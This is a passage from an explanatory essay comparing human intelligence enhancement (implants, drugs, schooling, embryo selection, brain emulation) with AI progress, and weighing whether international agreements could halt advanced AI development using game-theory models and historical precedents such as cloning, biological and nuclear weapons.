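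An implant could get around this limit only by improving the thinking itself. The closest device so far improves memory. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues recorded the activity of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, while epilepsy patients memorized pictures. Stimulating the region with each patient's own patterns improved their later recall by about 35%. The patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many had poor memories, so the result doesn't show that healthy people would benefit. Nobody has shown that an implant can improve reasoning, and neuroscientists don't know how neurons encode an abstract idea, so they couldn't yet program an implant to supply one.

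Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, openly aims at enhancement. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, partly from OpenAI, and plans to communicate with neurons through engineered molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. If this worked, it could reach far more of the brain with much less surgery, giving healthy people one less reason to refuse it. The company describes its work as long-term research and has not reported any improvement in human ability. Nobody knows when a successful device will exist, but surgeons could then fit it to millions of adults within a few years.

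### Drugs and schooling

Drugs work within an hour, but the gains are small. A 2020 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate, a treatment for attention disorders, improved healthy adults' performance on mental tests by about 0.2 standard deviations. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved it by about 0.1, and amphetamine had no clear effect. On the IQ scale, these gains would be 3 points or less, and they last only as long as the drug does. People may also work harder on these drugs without working better. In a 2023 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, 40 volunteers took one of the three drugs or a placebo and tried to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. On the drugs, they spent more time and made more moves, but the quality of each move fell.

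Education has a larger effect. In 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob analysed data on over 600,000 people, some of whom had stayed in school longer because the law changed, and found that each additional year raised IQ by 1 to 5 points. This is comparable to what the embryo companies promise, and it is available to people already alive. However, nobody knows whether a 25th year of education adds as much as a 12th, and schooling may improve particular skills more than general ability. Education helps more people reach the upper part of the existing human range but gives no reason to expect anyone to go beyond it.

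### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation, discussed earlier as an argument that machine intelligence is possible, would also be a form of human enhancement. It would preserve a human mind while moving it onto a computer, where it could run faster than a living brain and exist in many copies. This requires a sufficiently detailed scan of a particular brain, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer large enough to run the model.

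Mapping has progressed fastest. To map a piece of brain, researchers cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. Researchers finished mapping the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

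The largest human sample at this level of detail is a cubic millimetre of cortex, which Shapson-Coe and colleagues published in 2024. It contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the images take up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so images of it would fill roughly 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives. In 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, together with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of its neurons, made while the mouse watched films. Such recordings are valuable because a map alone doesn't show how a circuit behaves.

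Brain simulations are much larger than brain maps, but the largest ones don't copy any particular brain. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a model of a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They connected the neurons according to typical patterns, so the model doesn't reproduce any individual mouse's memories or habits.

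The best example of a simulation made from a complete map is of the fruit fly's brain. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues reported a model that took its connections from the map and gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This worked surprisingly well for such crude neurons. But the model doesn't learn or have changing moods, and predicting a few reflexes is far from reproducing everything a fly does.

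Researchers have had a complete map of the worm's wiring for 40 years and still have no simulation that reproduces its full behaviour. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, recorded how the others responded, and found that the wiring predicted the responses poorly. This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect distant cells they aren't directly connected to. A photograph of a dead brain doesn't show these signals, and it gives only a rough idea of how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

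A human emulation would need better measurements of living neurons and vastly more scanning. Researchers might learn general rules from flies and mice that let them infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, and AI already does much of the tracing that people once did by hand. Both could make progress much faster. But nobody has yet emulated even a worm well enough to test whether a copy keeps what its original had learned. The present scanning method also destroys the brain it maps, so the first person enhanced this way would have to be dead before the copy could run.

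## Which is likelier to come first, smarter machines or enhanced humans?

Smarter machines and enhanced humans should be judged by the same standard. Chalmers counts an AI as smarter than human only if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and a child selected for a few extra IQ points almost certainly won't be. The enhancements that might meet this standard are repeated embryo selection, large-scale gene editing, an implant that improves reasoning, and brain emulation, but none of them works in people yet. Machines haven't clearly met it either, though they already outperform everyone at some kinds of work.

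### A child selected in 2027

If parents choose an embryo by its polygenic score in spring 2027, the child will be born around the end of that year. The child could start a doctorate at 22, around 2050, and might finish it in 2055. The table compares this timeline with the AI forecasts given earlier.

| Forecast | Date | Age of the child |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: AI researchers better than the best human ones | Likely in 2027 | Not yet born |
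| Metaculus, weaker question | August 2028 | 8 months |
| Metaculus, stronger question | October 2032 | 4 years |
| AI Impacts: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 14 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 22 years |

The child has little chance of doing research before machines can do it better unless the last forecast is right. Embryo selection alone wouldn't make the child smarter than everyone else. Repeated selection might, but even on the optimistic schedule its first children would be born around 2035 and start research around 2057.

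The institute's experts gave AI roughly a 40% chance of reaching their standard by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If the additional 40 points are spread evenly over those 50 years, the chance by 2057 is about 46%. Someone who trusts these experts could therefore give the enhanced researchers slightly better than even odds of starting work first, provided that the biology works as planned and parents volunteer at once. Both conditions are doubtful, and machines could take over scientific research long before meeting the experts' broader standard.

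In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived before 2040. On that timeline, enhanced humans had a real chance of coming first. The case for expecting smarter machines first therefore depends heavily on how soon they arrive, and it would be much weaker if AI progress stalled for 30 years.

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. But Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, thought large gains would be difficult in a developed brain, because much of the variation in human ability comes from genes that act early in brain development. *We have to Upgrade*, the post he was answering, gave a guess of about 15 years until technology for upgrading people arrived and about six until people lost control of AI. One reader replied that even a prototype that already worked on chimpanzees would probably need 15 years of adaptation,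 ethical review and trials before people could use it.

### Learning from each attempt

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. A human generation of 25 years is about 23 times as long. After each release, developers can see what worked and use it in the next system. Someone who picked the wrong genetic variants for a child would learn of the mistake only when the child was old enough to test.

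Repeated embryo selection doesn't solve this problem. It might shorten the time between generations of embryos to about six months, but researchers can't measure an embryo's intelligence, so every round would rely on genetic scores they had calibrated on ordinary people before the first round.

In principle, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also applies to people. A reader of *SRG 4*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, rewrote it with an "ultraintelligent person" who can improve people better than anyone else. Chalmers also thought enhanced people might discover further enhancements. But with gains of 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, or about 1,225 years if each lasts 25 years. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expected gains from inherited genetic changes to accumulate over hundreds or perhaps thousands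 of years.

### Brains and machines compared

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, summarizes the advantages Bostrom saw in machines. Their owners can copy them, edit them, and add memory and processing power. The physical differences between machines and humans are also very large.

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of operation | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A processor runs through a few billion cycles a second |
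| Speed of signals | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 946 megawatts in the largest AI data centre |
| Size | About 1.4 litres, limited by the skull | As large as the owner can afford |

The first two rows greatly exaggerate how much faster machines think. The brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once. A person can recognize a face in about half a second, which is only enough time for about 100 neurons to fire one after another. Today's language models typically write dozens of words a second, while people speak fewer than three, so the machines' lead is useful but far less than a millionfold.

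The power figures can support either side. The data centre uses as much electricity as 47 million brains, so machines have far more room to grow, but they use that electricity very inefficiently. Size does not guarantee intelligence. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent. He suspected that growing complexity might eventually impose the same limit on machines and people.

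Machines have a clearer advantage in copying, since a company can give an improved model to all its customers the same day. Editing is also safer in software because developers can go back to an earlier version if a change does harm, which a surgeon can't do with a brain. But developers understand trained networks too poorly to edit them with much precision, so they mostly retrain them and test the result.

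In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that the limits of machine information processing "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced". Chalmers likewise expected that biology would limit a brain's speed and that its architecture might limit its thinking. He suspected that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion. Both claims concern how far each route can go, so enhanced humans could still come first. If they did, they would probably build the machines that overtook them.

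The answer also depends on definitions. Chalmers counts a person with a brain implant as artificial, so one who was intelligent enough would qualify as smarter-than-human AI, while a transhumanist would call the same person an enhanced human.

### The bird and the 747

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that scanning a person into a computer and gradually upgrading them would take so much computing power and knowledge that someone could have built an AI already. The computer would need far more useful power than the brain itself, because it would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought. Researchers with scanners that good would also have spent years studying neural circuits in detail. To upgrade the copy without driving it mad, they would have to understand how its parts produce intelligence.

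He compared the plan to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747. He thought it would be easier, though still hard, to build the aeroplane from scratch first and then use it, metaphorically, to upgrade the bird.

AI developers have since made rapid progress without understanding the brain in anything like this detail, which makes his conclusion about emulation look stronger. But the analogy is a weaker argument against genetic selection, because breeders can change a trait without knowing what most of the genes involved do. They made chickens four times as heavy this way.

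Yudkowsky's main argument against biological methods in general was that they would take too long. He feared that regulators would not allow the experiments, and noted that even geniuses need years to learn their field. He also saw little use in raising an average person's IQ to 140, since anyone who needs a researcher that clever can hire one. He was not very confident in his view, and wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people arrived in time.

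### Who collects the returns?

A company that trains a better model owns it and can sell its work. If the company paid to enhance a person instead, that person could work for someone else and would keep most of the gain as higher pay. The economist Gary Becker made the same point about education in *Human Capital* (1964), arguing that employers have little reason to pay for general skills that workers can take to a rival.

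The long wait also puts off investors. Suppose an enhancement raises someone's earnings by $10,000 a year from age 25 to 65. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay only about $9,000 at conception for all of that extra income. Parents or a government satisfied with 3% would value it at about $110,000. At that rate, a government that took 30% of the extra income in tax would have reason to spend up to about $33,000 on the enhancement.

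The argument from ownership explains why private investors prefer machines, but parents already pay for enhancement, and embryo-testing companies profit by selling them a service. Still, far more money goes to machines. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make about $730 billion of capital investments this year, about 2,600 times the $280 million or so raised in total by Merge Labs and Preventive, the two enhancement and embryo-editing start-ups described earlier. The comparison is rough, because neither figure covers a whole field and much of the four companies' spending is on ordinary cloud computing.

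Implants are a partial exception, because a company could keep owning the software an implant depends on and charge users a subscription. But the company would then have the same reason as any AI company to improve the software, and the user's brain would stay the same.

### Experiments on people

AI developers can train a system and delete it if it doesn't work, but researchers who want to enhance people need volunteers' consent and an ethics committee's approval, and an embryo can't consent. Regulators also mostly approve treatments for illness, and average intelligence isn't an illness. One reader of *We have to Upgrade* began a doctorate in neuroscience to work on enhancement and left partly because universities made it so hard to do research aimed at raising ability above normal.

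Even medical devices move slowly. Musk and his colleagues founded Neuralink in 2016, more than seven years before its first patient received an implant.

Pearce thought ethics committees would reject most formal proposals for genetic enhancement, and he expected "biohackers" to edit their own genes without permission instead. In 2017 the biohacker Josiah Zayner injected himself with CRISPR in front of an audience to make his arm muscles grow, with no visible result. People who experiment on themselves can start quickly, but they learn little from a single subject and no control. They could also do themselves lasting harm. Pearce gave the example of a strain of mice that learned better with extra copies of a gene but also became more sensitive to pain.

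Unlike the speed of neurons, these rules are political choices. A government could relax them for enhancement or impose equally strict ones on AI, so this reason for expecting machines first could disappear within a few years.

### Why Vinge thought enhancement was easier

Vinge judged in 1993 that intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He thought it ought to be easier to build on the abilities people already have than to work out what we are and then build machines with all the same qualities. He also believed amplification was already happening, mostly unnoticed, whenever someone improved access to information or communication. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test.

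He proposed projects that would combine people's intuition with computers' power, such as chess teams, tools for artists and networks that help groups work better together. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of all.

Vinge was right that computers and networks would make people far more capable. But he assumed that building an artificial mind would require understanding the natural one, and machine learning has largely avoided this. The internet, his best example of amplifying human intelligence, also helped AI by supplying much of the text from which language models learned. Vinge did foresee that advances in either amplification or AI would help the other.

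### Pearce's biohackers and Hanson's emulated workers

Pearce gives the most ambitious case for biology. He accepts that changing people one generation at a time is slow, so his case depends on adults editing their own genes later this century. In his scenario, they use limited AI to simulate each change before making it, and the intelligence they gain helps them design better changes. He calls this a "biointelligence explosion". He expects humans to live in symbiosis with AI and then be transformed rather than simply replaced.

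An AI that could predict what thousands of genetic changes would do to a living brain could probably also do much of AI research. The feedback loop Pearce describes would then run faster in software than in people, who would still have to wait for their cells to change.

Pearce also doubts that digital computers can match a conscious mind. He holds that machines have made no progress towards consciousness and that organic intelligence depends on it. If he is right, there should be important tasks at which machines keep failing. Machines have improved at mathematics and programming since 2012, so at least these two aren't among them.

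In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world in which brain emulation arrives before other kinds of human-level AI. Employers copy the most productive people and run the copies on computers, typically at about a thousand times human speed. Most workers are copies of fewer than a thousand original humans, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary people can no longer compete for jobs, so they live on their investments. The workers have human memories and personalities but can be copied and sped up like software, so the scenario involves both smarter machines and enhanced humans.

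Hanson expected brain emulation to come first partly because progress in other kinds of AI seemed slow. He had asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years, and a typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. AI progress has since been much faster, while nobody has yet convincingly emulated a worm. Shulman adds that researchers trying to emulate a person might learn enough about how parts of the brain compute to build a brain-inspired AI first. He considers emulation more promising as something to develop with the help of early AI, because owners could speed up, copy and gradually enhance the emulations.

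### Does a merged mind stay human?

Which comes first still matters if people merge with machines, as Kurzweil expects. He predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that the non-biological part of our intelligence would eventually predominate, because it would keep growing while the biological part stayed about the same. If the two contributions simply add up, and the merger makes a person a million times more intelligent, the gain he forecasts for 2045, the brain would supply about a millionth of the total.

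Chess shows how the human contribution to a human-computer team can shrink. In 1998, five years after Vinge suggested such teams, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help they liked, ahead of grandmasters with their own computers. Shoresh (2024) reports in *Modeling the Centaur* that in tournaments from 2005 to 2008, human-computer teams outperformed both the best humans and the best programs alone. Players said they had learned to recognize where they had an advantage over their program, even though it was stronger than any human.

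In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared games from the eight main freestyle events with games between programs. Human-computer teams played a striking share of the most accurate games in his data, according to Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). The post also said that programs might soon be so good that a human partner would add nothing.

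That seems to have happened. According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), from the same blog, the human's main job had usually been to decide which program to trust when several disagreed. Programs then became so strong that for years this didn't help. Choosing between them became useful again once there were strong programs that worked on quite different principles from each other, but now another program makes the choice.

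*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates two claims that people often confuse. If *P* is performance, then AI augments a person when

*P*(team) > *P*(human)

but a team achieves synergy only when

*P*(team) > max[*P*(human), *P*(AI)]

In a 2024 study of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open*, GPT-4 did better alone on difficult diagnoses than doctors did with its help. GPT-4 scored about 92% by itself, while the median score was 76% for doctors using it and 74% for doctors using ordinary references.

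Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 review of 106 experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Teams tended to outperform the better partner when that was the human, but not when it was the AI. Results were better for creating content than for making decisions, so the pattern may not apply to all research.

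A human partner can become a burden as a machine improves, even if the person's judgement stays equally good. Suppose a person catches half of a machine's mistakes but also wrongly overrules 1% of its correct decisions. If the machine makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the person corrects 100 and wrongly overrules eight correct decisions. If it makes only ten mistakes, the person corrects five and wrongly overrules about ten correct decisions.

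One reader of *SRG 4* argued that people and AI could work together as master and servant, with people supplying the initiative. Another had pointed out that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Both could be right for a while, since someone can lead without doing most of the work, as the owner of a company does. But if the AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a ten-second wait for human approval is equivalent to a person waiting nearly three hours. A rival that doesn't require approval gains a large advantage.

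Shulman expected the enhancements available before advanced AI to let people keep up for "a few weeks or months" at most. As AI research sped up and the brain stayed the same, a merged system would become basically an AI system. People remained useful for much longer in chess, where human-computer teams stayed ahead of computers alone for at least a decade after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. People could also remain useful for longer in other fields if AI improves slowly or the law requires a person to approve important decisions. But where machines become better at the work and people are free to hand over control, a merger looks more like a gradual route to smarter machines than an alternative to them.

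### Stopping AI to enhance people first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, want enhanced humans to come first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that governments first shut down the development of the most advanced AI. Scientists would then enhance a group of researchers to one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. These researchers would spend years or decades working out how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what people intend.

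They believe that today's researchers can't tell a real solution to this problem from one that only seems to work, much as alchemists couldn't tell that their methods for making gold were hopeless. More intelligent researchers might notice their own biases and recognize the limits of their knowledge. AI could do the research instead, but an AI clever enough to solve the problem might already be dangerous, and people would have no good way to check its answer. Enhanced humans would start with ordinary human emotions and motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, adds that enhanced humans might also design better treaties, and that there would be less reason to rush AI if they sped up science.

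However, intelligence doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence, and nobody can test whether it would do so in people smarter than anyone who has lived. Vinge worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and thought a mind built from nothing might be more benign than one descended from competitive animals. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a power grab is a reasonable fear. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in a carefully designed institution, but they call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work.

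Enhancing humans without halting AI development could bring smarter machines sooner. In The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that it would, because more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favoured enhancing people first, since he wanted a more competent generation to manage the change, even if it came somewhat earlier. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that enhancing human intelligence would probably reduce the risk of human extinction, but leaves how it might increase that risk to later parts.

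In 2008 Yudkowsky rejected waiting for enhanced people to solve the problem, because the plan would fail catastrophically if AI came first. The halt to AI development that he and Soares propose is meant to remove that danger. They say enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". This fits the usual prediction that machines will come first if nobody intervenes.

The halt would have to last decades. If the researchers came from repeated embryo selection, they might be born in 2035, finish their training around 2062 and need another ten years to solve the problem. A halt that began in 2027 would then last 45 years. For this reason, a contributor to *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* prefers methods that work on adults. If scientists found one in 15 years and the enhanced researchers again needed ten, the halt would last 25 years.

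## Could people decide not to build smarter machines?

A halt of 25 or 45 years would work only if every country able to build advanced AI held back throughout. Many people who call the singularity inevitable think this is impossible. They may agree that building smarter machines is a choice, but they expect someone to do it because anyone who holds back will lose out to a rival who builds them.

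### Why Vinge and Bostrom expected bans to fail

Vinge argued that work towards the singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected competition to undermine safety rules. Rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competitors would choose the unrestricted one.

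This is a strong argument against a ban by one country. It is weaker against a ban by every country, because then a country could get there first only by cheating. Vinge's claim that governments would fail even if all of them were frightened requires that they be unable to agree on a ban or unable to enforce one, and he gave no separate argument for that. He did think people could have some influence over how the singularity begins. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start, though he warned that nobody may know which push is the right one.

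In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development doesn't stop. If smarter-than-human AI is physically possible, the conjecture implies that people will eventually build it.

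The conjecture gives no date, so a ban that lasted 500 years and then failed would be consistent with it. It is also unclear whether a ban on advanced AI would count as development ceasing. If all other science continued, chips and knowledge of the brain would keep improving, which would make the ban easier to break and more likely to fail, but not certain to. The conjecture is also hard to test against history, because records of past inventions leave out technologies that were possible but that nobody developed.

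### Is the future of AI already written?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream but can't keep it from reaching the bottom. They conclude that machines able to replace human workers completely are inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to speed up their development or wait for someone else to build them. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job there. They therefore have an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

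Their first piece of evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Engineers in Britain and Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Inventions seem to arrive soon after they become possible, and Barnett and colleagues think AI follows the same pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train a system like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

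They also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been out of contact with Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, taxes, a nobility and professional soldiers.

The first kind of evidence shows that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to stop him or Héroult, so the example is weak evidence of what happens when governments oppose an invention. The comparison with the Aztecs is looser than Barnett and colleagues suggest. The Aztecs had no iron tools, and people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but not on carts, probably because they had no animals to pull carts. If similar societies can adopt iron thousands of years apart, a decision about AI could matter for a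 very long time.

People can also influence which version of a technology becomes standard. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of refrigerators, which could have burned gas but run on electricity because power companies influenced consumers' choices decades ago. This counts against the Mechanize essay's claim that humanity will develop its technologies in roughly the same way whatever people choose, but it doesn't show that people could have avoided refrigerators. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Barnett and colleagues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. That would be valuable if, for example, methods for controlling AI arrived before the AI they were meant to control.

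Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, raised a more basic objection. Barnett and colleagues assume that humanity will stay as badly coordinated as it is now, but its ability to act together may be growing. A civilization that could act deliberately could choose among technologies. Governments have learned to run institutions that nobody had in 1519, such as international weapons inspections. It is much less clear that they will learn to coordinate on AI before someone builds machines smarter than humans.

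### When does competition leave room for choice?

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to a singularity were motivational, such as a decision to stop the research, but he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government wouldn't try to prevent smarter-than-human machines, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build them first. Chalmers added that an arms race might begin once governments understood what was at stake.

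Motives would still matter after the first smarter-than-human machine was built. Chalmers suggested that such machines might decline to create successors, either because people had designed them that way or because successors would not be in the machines' interests. He accepted that a single machine keen to build a smarter one might be enough to make the singularity inevitable if it were the first smarter-than-human machine. If it came later, other machines might be able to stop it.

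In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that whether people control technology or it controls them depends mainly on the scale being studied. Someone studying one city over ten years will see people choosing and shaping technologies, while someone studying the whole world over centuries will see the same useful technologies spreading almost everywhere. He explained the larger pattern by economic and military competition, which pushes societies towards whatever technologies help them win.

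On this account, a technology is inevitable only to the extent that competition forces people to develop it. Japan's rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century, and the country did little to improve its guns during two centuries of peace. That changed after American warships arrived in 1853. The countries and companies that lead in AI today face strong competition, which supports Vinge. But there are few of them, and it is easier to imagine a few competitors agreeing not to build smarter machines than hundreds doing so.

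### The race as a game

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build smarter-than-human AI. Each most prefers to build it alone, which is worth 4. If neither builds it, each gets 3, and if both do, each gets 2. A country that holds back while the other builds gets 1. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A holds back** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

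If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it captures what is right in Vinge's argument. Both governments may understand that they are heading for the worse outcome, but neither can avoid it alone.

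These payoffs apply only if a country can control what it builds. Suppose instead that building has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. The payoff for building alone falls to 4(1 − *p*), which is less than 3 if *p* is more than one quarter. A country that expects its rival to hold back will then hold back too, so joint restraint becomes stable. Joint building is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to build gets 2(1 − *p*) by joining in and only 1 − *p* by holding back, which doesn't protect it from a disaster its rival causes.

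Each country's choice now depends on how much it trusts the other. If *s* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

*s* > (1 − *p*) / 3*p*

If the chance of disaster is 30%, a country has to be at least 78% confident that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice. At 40% it needs 50% confidence, and at 50% only 33%. Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore partly make up for a lack of trust, if both sides believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain, while Barnett and colleagues expect the benefits of full automation to far exceed the costs. Two governments that disagreed this much would assign different payoffs to the same choices.

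Racing may make a disaster more likely, since a country in a hurry has less time for testing. Suppose the risk is 40% if one country builds and 80% if both do. If both build, each then gets a payoff of 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, while a country that holds back as its rival builds gets 0.6. Holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, described a similar situation in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an article for Time. She imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far bank, where anyone who sprints may break the ice under everyone, including themselves.

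The model leaves out the companies that build the machines. A government can change the payoffs for companies in its country by punishing any that build a banned system. No authority can do this to a powerful state, so a treaty has to make restraint worthwhile in some other way.

### What verification adds

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. It raises *s* in the second game by giving each country reason to believe its rival is holding back. In the original prisoner's dilemma, that belief alone doesn't help, because a country does better by building even when it is certain its rival will hold back. Verification helps there only if the rival can respond to a violation.

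Suppose the payoffs come every year for ten years. Two countries that keep an agreement not to build get 30 each. A country that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and starts building too, and 2 a year after that. If the cheating stays hidden for two years, the cheater gets 8 + 16 = 24, which is less than the 30 it would get by keeping the agreement. If the cheating stays hidden for six years, the cheater gets 24 + 8 = 32, which is more. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating in this example if they would discover it within five years.

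An intelligence explosion would leave inspectors much less time to catch a cheat. If a one-year head start gave the cheat a lead that nobody could close, a rival's later response wouldn't matter, so inspectors would have to find the project within that year.

Large AI projects are fairly easy to find now. The biggest data centres use as much power as a city and are visible to satellites. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so governments could count chips from the factory onwards. Projects would become harder to find as they needed fewer chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 550 in five years, few enough to fit in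 an ordinary building. A lasting agreement might therefore have to restrict not only chips but also research on efficient methods, which is much harder to inspect.

### How long could restraint last?

Even a good agreement might fail eventually. If the chance of failure is *h* each year, the chance that it fails at some point within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If restraint has a 2% chance of failing each year, it has about a 64% chance of failing within 50 years. At 0.5% a year, the chance is about 22%. The 45-year halt described earlier would have a 40% chance of lasting to the end at the higher rate and an 80% chance at the lower one. Over a long enough time, any constant rate above zero makes failure practically certain, which is the best argument that bans can only delay smarter machines.

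But the rate needn't be constant. It could rise as chips get cheaper and methods improve. If it started at 0.5% a year and doubled every decade, the chance of failure within 50 years would be about 80%. It could also fall as inspectors gained experience and people got used to the ban. If it started at 2% a year and halved every decade, the chance of failure would be about 32% within 50 years and about 33% over all future time. Restraint would then probably last forever, although the yearly risk would never reach zero.

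The rate would also vary with events. A war or a change of government might bring more danger in one year than in the previous twenty combined, while a frightening accident might make the ban safer for decades. Nobody knows the rate, either. If yearly rates of 2% and 0.5% seemed equally likely at the start, 50 years of successful restraint would raise the probability of the lower rate to 68%.

The formula assumes that a ban can't be restored after it first fails. That might be true of a ban on superintelligence, although with many technologies a government can punish the people responsible and restore the ban, as China did after He Jiankui edited human embryos.

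### Technologies that people held back from

In 1996, Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then prohibited human reproductive cloning, though the United States has never passed a federal ban, and 30 years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese scientists have cloned monkeys. Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a counterexample to their view. They add, reasonably, that a country which cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for any advantage, so countries have given up very little by holding back so far.

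Biological weapons show what can happen without inspections. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, partly because its generals saw little use for weapons that act slowly and unpredictably. An international ban took effect in 1975 with no way of checking whether countries obeyed it. The Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

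Nuclear weapons are the Mechanize essay's main example of a technology too powerful to give up. The United States built the first ones largely because it feared a German bomb, and it carried on after learning in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but his colleagues stayed. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has proved easier than preventing the first ones. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Inspectors can monitor uranium and plutonium, which has made cheating difficult but not impossible. Countries can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did in 2003, three years before it tested a bomb.

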